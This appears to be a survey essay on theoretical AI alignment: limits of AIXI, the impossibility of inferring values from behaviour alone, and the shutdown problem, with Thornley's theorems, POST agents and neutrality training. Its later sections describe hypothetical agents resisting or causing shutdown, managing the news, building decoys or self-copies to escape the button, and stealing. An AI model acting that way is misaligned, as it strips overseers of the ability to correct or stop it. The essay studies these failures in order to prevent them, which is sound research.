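Whether this works depends on the prior. Suppose hell has a starting date, so that leaving the ferry is harmless before step *T* and ruinous afterwards. Suppose also that the prior spreads its 99% over the possible dates, with half of it on *T* = 1, a sixth on *T* = 2, and in general 1/(*T*(*T* + 1)) on each *T*. A thousand forced steps off the ferry, all with positive rewards, rule out every date up to 1,000. The weight left on hell is 0.99/1,001, or about 0.001, against 0.01 for the ordinary mixture. The robot's probability of hell is now about 9%, and it will take the bridge if the bridge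 seems to offer high rewards. But if the prior had put its entire 99% on *T* = 1,001, the training would have ruled out none of that weight, and the robot would go back to the ferry as soon as the operators let go of the controls.

Nobody would choose that prior on purpose. A more realistic difficulty is that some hypotheses are too dangerous to test. If an agent's prior assigns high probability to a world where blowing up the sun brings enormous rewards, the operators can't correct the prior by letting the agent try it. Training can correct a prior about things that somebody is able and willing to demonstrate.

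*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Nathan Young, 2026) gives a theory of training for predictors. Its method puts a prior over universal machines and updates it on a set of example sequences. The average excess error falls to zero as the set grows, so data can make up for a poor choice of machine. But the theorem is about passive prediction, where the examples don't depend on what the predictor does. The robot never produced the examples it needed, though it could learn about the bridge from the records of other agents who had crossed it.

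### What remains of the ideal

In the abstract of their 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter write that AIXI "may still serve as a gold standard for AI", and in the same sentence call it a relative theory that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Researchers still use similar language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard because it considers the most general environments, and then describes the dogmatic prior. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, describes AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence.

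Genewein and colleagues specify that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, although AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. The theorems of 2010 and 2015 don't contradict this claim. But the claim is weak, because AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes expected reward under that prior. The delivery robot's policy of reading the sign first was optimal in the same sense, for one particular prior. If the prior put 0.95 on the bridge being open, going straight there would be faster, taking 12 minutes on average instead of 12.75.

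The remark is consistent with the theorems if "gold standard" means the best agent for a prior that somebody has already fixed, but not if it means a standard for comparing agents in general. Switching universal machines can turn the most intelligent agent into one of the least intelligent. Units of length are arbitrary too, but switching from metres to feet never changes which of two planks is longer. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. That is sensible advice, but the data would then supply much of what the universal prior was supposed to supply.

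Other recent work has moved away from proving that AIXI is optimal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than reward, and notes how hard it is to prove objective optimality for agents meant to succeed in almost any environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state precisely and prove how AIXI fails as a model of an agent that is part of its world.

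The strawman charge is weak against these refutations, because serious researchers held the refuted views, and the researcher who made the conjecture accepted the counterexample. Leike and Hutter ended by asking what a good criterion of optimality for a general agent would be. Cohen and colleagues' theorem rules out the most natural answer, that the agent should eventually do as well as possible everywhere, by showing that we shouldn't want such an agent in a dangerous world. The better question is now how much an agent should risk to learn, and whose judgement it should rely on when a mistake would be permanent. Mentee is an answer only for agents with a mentor they can trust.

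## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

AIXI and Mentee are both given their rewards. An AI that works for people has to find out what they value, and one obvious source of evidence is their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem in 2000. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted models of how people and animals learn, and reward functions for artificial agents.

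These methods also need to assume something about how the agent's reward leads to its actions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student seems to like losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them if we assume that students are rational, but seems to have wanted to finish on time if we assume that students underestimate how long work takes. An AI that instead attributed the behaviour to short-sightedness might decide that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

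Most methods for inferring values from behaviour make one of three assumptions. The simplest is that the agent always acts optimally. Another is Boltzmann rationality, on which the agent is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. If Ana values coffee 2 units more than tea, she chooses coffee with probability *e*²/(*e*² + 1), or about 88%. The third, maximal causal entropy, is that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

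### Three explanations of a cup of coffee

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can infer without any such assumption. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the person's reward function and *p* is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

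Suppose that Ana always chooses coffee over tea. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Ana's choice | What an AI maximising this reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee | Coffee |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee | Tea |
| Fixed rule: always takes coffee | 0 | 0 | Coffee | Either |

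Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof is that, for any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy.

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what Ana would do in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help. If she switches to tea when coffee costs more than $5, an anti-rational Ana with the opposite reward would switch at the same price, because −*R* is lowest exactly where *R* is highest. Asking her doesn't help either, since her policy includes what she says, and an anti-rational Ana would ask for coffee because she doesn't want it.

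This ignorance can be expensive. The regret of a policy is the difference between the value it achieves and the best achievable value. Let *M* be the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward function, and suppose that policy π′ has this regret under *R*. Now let the AI follow any policy π. Under −*R*, it could have followed π′ instead, so its regrets under *R* and −*R* add up to at least

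$$\big[V_R(\text{best})-V_R(\pi)\big]+\big[V_R(\pi)-V_R(\pi')\big]=M.$$

One of the two regrets must therefore be at least *M*/2. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, an AI that chooses the wrong drink for Ana could lose at most 2 units of reward, the difference between a drink worth −1 and one worth 1. An AI that always serves coffee could lose that much, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1. The AI therefore gets the best guarantee by tossing a coin and ignoring everything Ana does.

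### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The no-free-lunch theorems, which assume that every possible problem has equal weight, pose a similar difficulty for machine learning. The usual solution is to give simple hypotheses more weight. After seeing 0 and 1 alternate a hundred times, we expect them to go on alternating, although infinitely many other continuations fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's second and more surprising result is that favouring simple hypotheses does not solve the problem of inferring values from behaviour.

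They measure complexity as Solomonoff did, by the length of the shortest program. Suppose that the shortest program for Ana's entire policy is a million bits long. No compatible pair can be much shorter, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do this is short. But we can build three degenerate pairs by adding a few instructions to the policy's program:

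- a planner that follows Ana's policy whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what Ana does and 0 for anything else;
- the same planner and reward as in the previous pair, both with their signs reversed.

If the extra instructions take 100 bits, all three pairs are about as short as a compatible pair can be. An AI that accepted the first pair would have no reason to do anything for Ana. If it accepted the second, it would aim for her to keep acting exactly as she does, including her mistakes.

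The pair we would consider correct, which Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable, also has a reversed version, (−*p*, −*R*). A preference for simplicity may not rule this version out, even though it is written with two extra minus signs. Engineers often describe a rational agent as minimising costs, which is equivalent to the reversed pair, and this description is no longer than the usual one. An AI could mistake the costs for rewards and maximise them.

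Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture one step of the argument, that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They believe this because the reasonable pair has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a reasonable pair would have to account for why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about which behaviour is rational, and nobody has found a simple method of separating values from mistakes.

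These are good reasons to think that the reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the behaviour it explains. If Ana's brain contains something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain them too. The degenerate pairs, which we build from that program, would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. Nobody has proved or refuted this. Even if it is true, a difference of a few bits could disappear in a different programming language, as the work on AIXI showed. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds only for "reasonable" languages, because in some language a single symbol stands for the correct pair.

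Adjusting the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar degenerate pairs remain simple when the measure also counts running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that uses the fixed rule in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the other half might still qualify.

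### Harmless ambiguity

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 7 for coffee and 5 for tea lead to the same choices as 1 and 0, and an AI that maximised either would serve Ana equally well. More observations can remove other ambiguity, such as whether Ana prefers tea to water when nobody has seen her choose between them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments can make the inferred reward reliable in new ones, even if the observer never identifies it completely. But such results assume a known model of the agent's rationality, and without one the reversed pair fits equally well in every environment.

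In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares the problem with physics. No experiment could distinguish general relativity from a theory that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer can use either theory, because their predictions are the same. Two theories of someone's values can also make the same predictions, yet lead an AI to do opposite things. A commenter gives the example of people who don't take heroin. One theory is that they don't want it, and another is that they do want it, as their behaviour after trying it would suggest, and are making a mistake by abstaining.

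### Three reviewers

Three anonymous reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) appear on the paper's page at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. They show how people outside the small field of agent theory judged the result.

One reviewer rated the paper's quality, originality and significance as excellent, and thought it gave a theoretical reason for further work on modelling human irrationality. Another thought it made strong claims with few facts to support them and no experiments on people. This reviewer doubted the paper would have much impact, because they thought it offered few solutions and that existing methods performed well enough despite the ambiguity.

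That objection is fair if the purpose is imitation, because the degenerate pair that rewards doing what Ana does is perfect for copying her. But Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with AI that should help someone do better than they do now, and the pair is useless for that.

The third reviewer said that Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved the no-free-lunch part in 2017, in a paper about agents with corrupted reward signals, and advised emphasising the simplicity result more. The reviewer also objected that the version under review assumed without justification that the correct pair was complex. The authors' reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the score. Nobody on the panel disputed that the ambiguity exists, and the most critical technical review came from the reviewer who called the main insight novel and important.

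### Learning the biases from data

To avoid assuming what people's biases are, Shah and colleagues proposed training a neural network to learn the planner from data. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as an immediate obstacle to this idea, so they added assumptions. One was that people plan in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because an anti-rational planner can also be the same everywhere, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the AI knows the person's true rewards in some tasks.

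The experiments used simulated agents moving around small grids. Some agents were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half of all the agents also acted with random noise. The score was the percentage of the maximum reward that an AI would get by planning with the inferred reward function. The average score was 86% when the network started out as a nearly optimal planner and 3% when it did not.

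When tested on an optimal agent in new grids, the network without the near-optimal start still predicted more of the actions correctly, 72% against 64% for the network with it. But acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 3% of the maximum, against 89% for the other network. This is the situation the theorem describes, since fitting the behaviour better did not reveal what the agent wanted.

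Learning the biases also had a drawback. When the agent was optimal, an exact planning algorithm that assumed optimality scored 98%, compared with about 87% for the neural network methods. But the exact algorithm's score fell to 9% when the agent was Boltzmann-rational.

Biases can even help reveal what a person values, if the observer models them correctly. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan describe someone standing near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person walks away whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one they prefer.

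### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Any assumption about human rationality will be at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors matter. The assumption that people are optimal is not robust to any error, while the assumption that they are Boltzmann-rational is robust to some. For example, if Ana chooses coffee 88% of the time, an algorithm that assumes she makes fewer mistakes than she does will infer that her preference is 1 unit instead of 2, but it will still serve coffee. More generally, the Boltzmann model identifies the right optimal policies for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

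None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount rate, which determines how much less the agent values later rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error. In 2022 they had presumed that a small error would do only a little damage.

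Suppose that Ana values tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's, and refuses an offer that would leave her 1 unit worse off overall. An algorithm that assumes 91% could explain her refusal by inferring that the offer brings her 1,000 units today and costs her 1,100 tomorrow:

$$1000-0.91\times1100=-1.$$

But at her real rate of 90%, those rewards make the offer worth 1,000 − 990 = 10, so an AI that used them with that rate would urge her to accept.

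Small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Under a Boltzmann model, choosing coffee 50.1% of the time implies that Ana prefers coffee, while choosing it 49.9% of the time implies the opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every continuous model, meaning one in which small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour.

Both results, however, are about the worst case. Serving Ana the wrong drink matters little if she is almost indifferent, but the distance measure ignores how strong her preferences are. The discounting example needs huge rewards that almost cancel, and an algorithm that preferred small rewards would avoid them. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions in this way, as long as the true one is still included. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*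 (2024), they also note that in Chan and colleagues' experiments, wrong models caused large errors but better models reduced them. They conclude that people should use these methods cautiously, check the inferred rewards and combine them with other evidence.

### Choosing the assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which rewards are plausible or what counts as a mistake. No amount of observation can supply them. In 2019 Armstrong proposed a research programme for making them explicit. People would supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combining preferences, and the AI would do most of the inferring (Future of Life Institute, *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, 2019).

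The programme starts with partial preferences, such as a judgement that one outcome is better than another, together with the mental model the person was using at the time. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, it then sorts preferences into levels, with preferences about other preferences higher up, and combines them from the top down into a utility function. Ana's wish to stop wanting coffee could therefore change the weight given to her wish for coffee. But a different rule for combining the levels could produce a different utility function, and we could not tell from Ana's behaviour which rule was right.

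Recent methods also add assumptions, usually narrower ones:

- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that people maximise utility but find it costly to pay attention, and estimates sets of possible utilities and attention costs.
- *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what they like. If they merely learn well enough in the long run, an observer can infer only their preferred action in each situation, and learning more requires stronger assumptions such as Boltzmann rationality.
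- *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has a robot ask people to demonstrate a task again while attending to something they had neglected. The robot then assumes that they are more rational about it the second time.
- *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) assumes that some players are approximately optimal, and looks for a reward that preserves their strategic behaviour instead of the exact reward.

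*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a method that always finds a well-defined reward, but notes that this may not be the agent's own reward if the method's model of behaviour is false. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from rewards to the agent's beliefs about how the world works. It examines which actions an AI might take in new conditions, given what its past behaviour leaves uncertain.

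### How people manage

People infer one another's values every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, and that people can do this only because they share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. For example, nobody who sees Ana trip on the stairs concludes that she wanted to fall.

The reply doesn't refute the theorem, but it explains how people can infer values and makes the theorem less alarming. Designers need to give an AI the assumptions that people already use, not discover how to infer values from nothing. This may still be difficult, because judgements that feel simple to us can be very hard to write down. A system could learn to imitate such judgements from examples, but its designers would then be assuming that the people who made the judgements were usually right.

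Evidence from inside the agent might also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one of his 990 possible hands can beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice bets that she has the better hand, either because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and thinks his confidence means he has the better hand. Her choice is the same in both cases. If she were a program, we could read her code and see whether she calculated the odds or studied Bob. Even then, we would have to assume that a variable called "probability of winning" represents that probability, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

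*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the more basic objection that human behaviour does not even approximately maximise a reward, because people have limited time to think, hold values that they can't compare, and construct some preferences only when they need them. If so, there may be no correct pair to find. This is a version of the strawman charge, but accepting it would do little to help an AI infer values from behaviour, since the AI would still need some way to decide which of Ana's actions to treat as mistakes.

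### What the assumptions cost

Hardly anyone would build an AI that assumed people were as likely to be anti-rational as rational, so the first theorem's assumptions fit few real systems. But people did hope to learn biases from data alone, and Shah and colleagues called this hope almost natural. The theorem exposed an assumption behind it.

The theorem directly guided their experiment and Armstrong's own programme. Its influence on other work is less clear. Christiano had described the difficulty in 2015, and Owain Evans and colleagues were already modelling particular biases by then. Skalse and Abate cite the theorem, but they ask what happens after somebody has chosen a model, which would matter even if the theorem were false.

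Assuming that people are roughly rational is enough to exclude the reversed pair, and it raised the score in Shah and colleagues' experiment from 3% to 86%. But distinguishing a person's real preferences from their weaknesses takes much more detailed assumptions, and an AI can act on those with great confidence even if they are false.

These methods have had only limited tests on the systems that matter most. Shah and colleagues used simulated agents whose true rewards they knew, but no one knows the true rewards of real people, so inferences about them can't be checked in the same way. Companies do train language models on people's choices between answers, usually assuming that people tend to choose the answer they prefer. That assumption works well enough to make the models useful, but it gives no way to distinguish an answer people have good reason to prefer from one that merely exploits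 their biases.

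## Theorems about agents that accept shutdown

An AI that has learned the wrong values from people's behaviour is less dangerous if people can switch it off. Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero doesn't pose this problem, because it doesn't model the possibility of being switched off and couldn't prevent it. The difficulty arises with agents that understand what the button does and can affect whether someone presses it.

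### Making shutdown worth as much as work

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong described a broader aim, corrigibility. Thorstad (2026) lists their four requirements in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

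A simple approach is to give the agent some utility for being shut down. Suppose the delivery robot expects to deliver 10 more parcels if it keeps running, and each parcel is worth 1. If shutdown is worth 5, the robot gains by protecting itself from the button. If shutdown is worth 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly. To remove both incentives, shutdown must be worth exactly 10, and that value changes whenever the robot expects to deliver more or fewer parcels.

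Armstrong had proposed a correction that adjusts itself, known as utility indifference:

$$U=\begin{cases}U_{\text{work}} & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_{\text{off}}+\theta & \text{if somebody does}\end{cases}$$

For each action the agent considers, θ takes whatever value makes the two cases equally good on average, so the agent gains nothing by changing the chance that someone presses the button.

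One of the two faults Soares and colleagues found in this design is that the agent has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. If the button's wire corrodes, the agent won't spend even a minute repairing it, because it values a working button no more than a broken one.

The other fault is that the agent can raise its expected utility by "managing the news". Suppose the robot will deliver 100 parcels tomorrow in good weather and none in a storm. The two are equally likely, so it expects to deliver 50. It could arrange for an assistant to press the button if there is a storm. The button would then stay unpressed only in good weather, so the "unpressed" case would be worth 100, and the correction would raise the "pressed" case to 100 as well. The robot's expected utility would double even though it would deliver no more parcels, so it would give up some deliveries to make this arrangement.

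### Three choices about a button

Soares and colleagues proved their results for agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's three theorems of 2024 apply to a wider class. In the first, the agent can leave the button alone, in which case it thinks someone will press it with probability *g*. It can also try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to *h*. Let *P* be what the agent expects to get if someone presses the button and *U* what it expects if nobody does. The three actions then amount to three lotteries:

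$$\begin{aligned}\text{Prevent: }& fP+(1-f)U\\ \text{Leave: }& gP+(1-g)U\\ \text{Cause: }& hP+(1-h)U\end{aligned}\qquad f<g<h$$

Thornley assumes six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, using predictions of what it would do next.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, as long as everything else is the same.
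- Moving probability between outcomes it is indifferent about makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
- It prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it prefers a higher chance of *X* rather than *Y*. In symbols, for *p* > *q*, it prefers *X* to *Y* if and only if it prefers *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Y* to *qX* + (1 − *q*)*Y*.

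The First Theorem is that such an agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers *U* to *P*, and Cause if it prefers *P* to *U*. Under the third and fourth conditions, how good *U* is doesn't depend on which action led to it, and the same is true of *P*, so the actions differ only in how likely they make each outcome. By the last condition, the agent then wants the highest available chance of the outcome it prefers.

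The size of the preference doesn't matter. Suppose that staying on is worth 10 to the robot, and that *f*, *g* and *h* are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Value of being shut down | Prevent | Leave | Cause | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 9.999 | 9.995 | 9.991 | Prevent |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Any of the three |
| 10.01 | 10.001 | 10.005 | 10.009 | Cause |

Changing the value of shutdown by one thousandth is enough to make the robot interfere with the button. Even when the values are equal, the theorem does not guarantee that the robot will leave the button alone.

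### Why agents are rarely indifferent

The First Theorem would not apply to an agent that had no preference about shutdown. The Second Theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences can rarely lack such a preference. Completeness means that whenever the agent prefers neither of two options, it regards them as exactly equal. If its preferences are also transitive and it regards *X* and *Y* as equal, then it must prefer to *Y* anything it prefers to *X*, and anything it considers worse than *X* it must also consider worse than *Y*.

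Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It prefers a short life with 5 facts to a short life with 4, and so on down to 0, and it ranks long lives the same way. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with 5 facts and a long life with 3, it must prefer a long life with 4 facts to that short life, and that short life to a long life with 2. The agent can therefore be indifferent between a given short life and at most one long life, so it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either to be shut down early or to carry on. Training it to care less about how many facts it discovers could reduce this number, but would make the agent less useful.

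The First Theorem assumes that interfering with the button uses no resources. Real agents might leave it alone because interference takes time and energy. The Third Theorem is about how much an agent will give up to delay shutdown. Here ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ denotes a life in which the agent discovers 6 facts at the first step and 2 at the second, then shuts down. A reasonably patient agent prefers 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, so it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. If it is also indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, because the extra step achieves nothing, then by transitivity it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would give up all 50 facts at the first step to delay shutdown by one step.

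The general theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when shutdown comes. If such an agent would accept a loss now for a large enough gain later, then in some cases it will also accept a loss to prevent shutdown or to cause it, and the more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept.

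### From the theorems to a proposal

Thornley went through the conditions to see which a designer could drop. An agent would be of little use if it didn't think even one step ahead or didn't care about its chances of getting what it prefers. A designer could train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, but an agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, mislead the people in charge, or make copies of itself that don't respond to it. Nobody could be confident that the dislike covered all these cases or was strong enough to outweigh a large gain from interfering.

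That left three candidates. Utility indifference drops the first condition and has the faults already described. Impatience makes the agent less useful. The third is to drop completeness, which Thornley mentioned as work in progress.

An agent with incomplete preferences can have a gap between two options, meaning that it prefers neither but doesn't regard them as equal. In one of Thornley's later examples, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with the chips to mint without. If they regarded pistachio and mint as exactly equal, they would prefer mint with the chips to pistachio. An agent with a similar gap between shutting down and staying on could still lack a preference after one of those options became slightly better.

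Completeness is a condition of the Second and Third Theorems but not the First. An agent with a gap between *U* and *P* can meet all six conditions of the First Theorem, but the theorem then doesn't predict what the agent will do. Without completeness, the theorems therefore prove neither that the agent will interfere with the button nor that it will leave it alone.

The link between these theorems and later work is documented more directly than for most results in this field. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) starts its argument from the theorems of 2015 and 2024, notes that both assume complete preferences, and calls incomplete preferences a natural solution. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), the first paper on training such agents, also describes the proposal as a way to get around the theorems.

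However, Thornley both proved the 2024 theorems and made the proposal, and was already working on the proposal when the theorems appeared. These papers explain why the design should work, but not which idea came first. In the agreement problem for unreliable computers, by contrast, Ben-Or responded to a theorem that other people had proved. Economists had also studied incomplete preferences since at least 1962. Still, the theorems were the stated reason for choosing this design, and other researchers then joined Thornley in training agents to follow it.

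### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Most kinds of incomplete preferences would not help make an agent accept shutdown, so Thornley proposes a specific kind. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, where length is the time until shutdown. He calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

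"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers *X* to *Y* if it always chooses *X*, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST agent that could choose how long it operates would choose at random and then do as well as it could in the time available.

This seems dangerous, since an agent might also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that real agents can't choose exactly how long they will run. Resisting shutdown makes an early one less likely than allowing it does, but a competent agent always leaves some chance of each length. The agent is therefore choosing between lotteries that contain the same lengths with different probabilities.

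Thornley then adds a condition that competent agents should meet. If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference among lengths of life shouldn't give anything up to change how likely each length is. Thornley calls this property Neutrality and proves that it follows from POST and a few such conditions.

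His example is an agent that wants only paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer life more likely:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each trajectory length. At both lengths, allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip, so it always allows shutdown, even though nobody wanted an agent that makes paperclips. The proposal is therefore a safeguard for when designers have failed to give the agent the right goals.

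The argument holds only if resisting shutdown makes the agent less able to pursue its goals. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because resistance takes resources that the agent could have used for those goals. One exception is an agent that builds a factory on top of the shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. Having several separate ways to shut the agent down would deal with most accidents of this kind.

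### The price of ignoring survival

Comparing actions length by length doesn't always settle the matter, since one action may be better for a short life and another for a long one. Thornley therefore derives a stronger property, under which the agent chooses the lottery *X* with the highest total

$$\sum_{l}u(X\mid l),$$

where *u*(*X* | *l*) is the expected utility of *X* if the agent's life has length *l*. The formula contains no probabilities of the lengths themselves. The agent behaves as you might if you were certain that nothing you did could affect when you would die.

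Such an agent can still plan ahead. Suppose it can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. If we simply add the dollars each plan earns in a short life and in a long one, the first plan scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second plan.

But such an agent takes no care to avoid being shut down. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 99% chance of staying on long enough to earn another $100, or steal $2, with only a 1% chance of staying on that long. Honest work brings in $100 on average and stealing $3. The agent steals anyway, because stealing leaves it a dollar better off whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is a reasonable defence if they notice in time and the harm is reversible.

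A neutral agent may also manage the news by building a device that resists shutdown only if a coin lands heads, because a long life would then be a sign of good fortune. Thornley expects the resources needed to build such devices to discourage agents from building them, but the proof does not establish this.

### Rewarding variety

To make an agent choose at random between lengths of life, Thornley and colleagues pay it less for repeating itself. The agent plays many rounds in the same small world, collecting coins. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

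$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\times\frac{c}{m},$$

where *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose its present length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a life of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two lives in all of the first ten rounds, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Switching to the shorter life multiplies it by 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69.

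The agent can't observe or remember earlier rounds, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible in the time available.

The first experiments used a simple learning algorithm in a grid of squares. Each round ended after four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The agent could reach a coin worth 2 in a short round and a coin worth 3 in a long one. Ten agents trained with the new reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 rounds each.

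They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing the two equally often. Usefulness was the share of the available coins an agent collected, given the length it had chosen. Agents trained with the new reward had an average neutrality of 0.99 and a usefulness of 0.90. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button, and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. Agents took about equally long to learn to collect coins with either reward.

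Designers of real agents won't know *m* exactly, so another experiment left *m* out and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10.

These agents learned one grid at a time. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. With two standard learning algorithms, the new reward gave neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77, while ordinary training gave 0. Usefulness under the new reward was 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 under ordinary training. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the new agents' randomness may have kept them from memorising those grids.

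### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training questions described a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offered four options: a good or a bad result in a short time, and a good or a bad result in a longer time. On 500 questions about new kinds of task, Qwen's neutrality rose from 0.01 to 1.00 and Llama's from 0.71 to 1.00, to two decimal places. Both models almost always chose one of the two good results.

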